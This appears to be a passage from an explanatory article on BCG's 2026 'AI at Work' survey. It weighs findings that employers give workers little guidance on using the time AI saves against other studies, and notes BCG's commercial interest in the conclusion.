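Many employers give workers little or no guidance on how to use the time AI saves them. BCG's *AI at Work* (June 2026) surveyed 11,749 white-collar workers in 14 markets. Among regular AI users, 61 percent said their organisation gave them limited or no guidance on this. The figure was 66 percent for frontline employees, whom BCG defines as office workers with no managerial responsibilities.

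Without guidance, an employee may guess that her manager wants more output. In the same survey, 60 percent of respondents said AI had raised the standard for "good enough" work, and 52 percent said they spent more time reviewing and correcting AI output. A manager could remove some of that pressure with little effort by saying plainly that a report written faster doesn't have to be longer.

BCG also found that 74 percent of frontline employees used AI regularly, and that 42 percent of those users saved at least a full working day a week. That is about 31 percent of all frontline employees, compared with 9 percent of workers in the American survey by Lazer and colleagues. The American survey included restaurants, shops and other workplaces where people use AI less, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, but BCG's figure is a poor guide to the whole workforce.

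Among people who had used AI regularly for more than a year, the share who enjoyed their work more was 25 percentage points higher for those with clear guidance on how to use the time it saved. Companies that give such guidance may also be better run in other ways, so the guidance may not explain the whole difference. BCG sells advice on reorganising companies around AI, so it has an interest in showing that employers need more direction.

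BCG and the Berkeley researchers also seem to want different things from that guidance. According to BCG, Sylvain Duranton, a co-author of its survey, said that "Employees don't push back on AI intensity" and that they thrive when the strategy is clear. Employees in the Berkeley study didn't push back at first either, but some later felt overstretched. BCG warns that saved time "leaks out of the organization" unless employers track and deliberately reinvest it. An employer who took this literally would treat rest as a loss and might fill every saved hour with new work.

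Guidance would protect workers better if it let them keep some of the time AI saves. Dana's manager, for example, could have told her to keep the two hours a week she took off in the first month.
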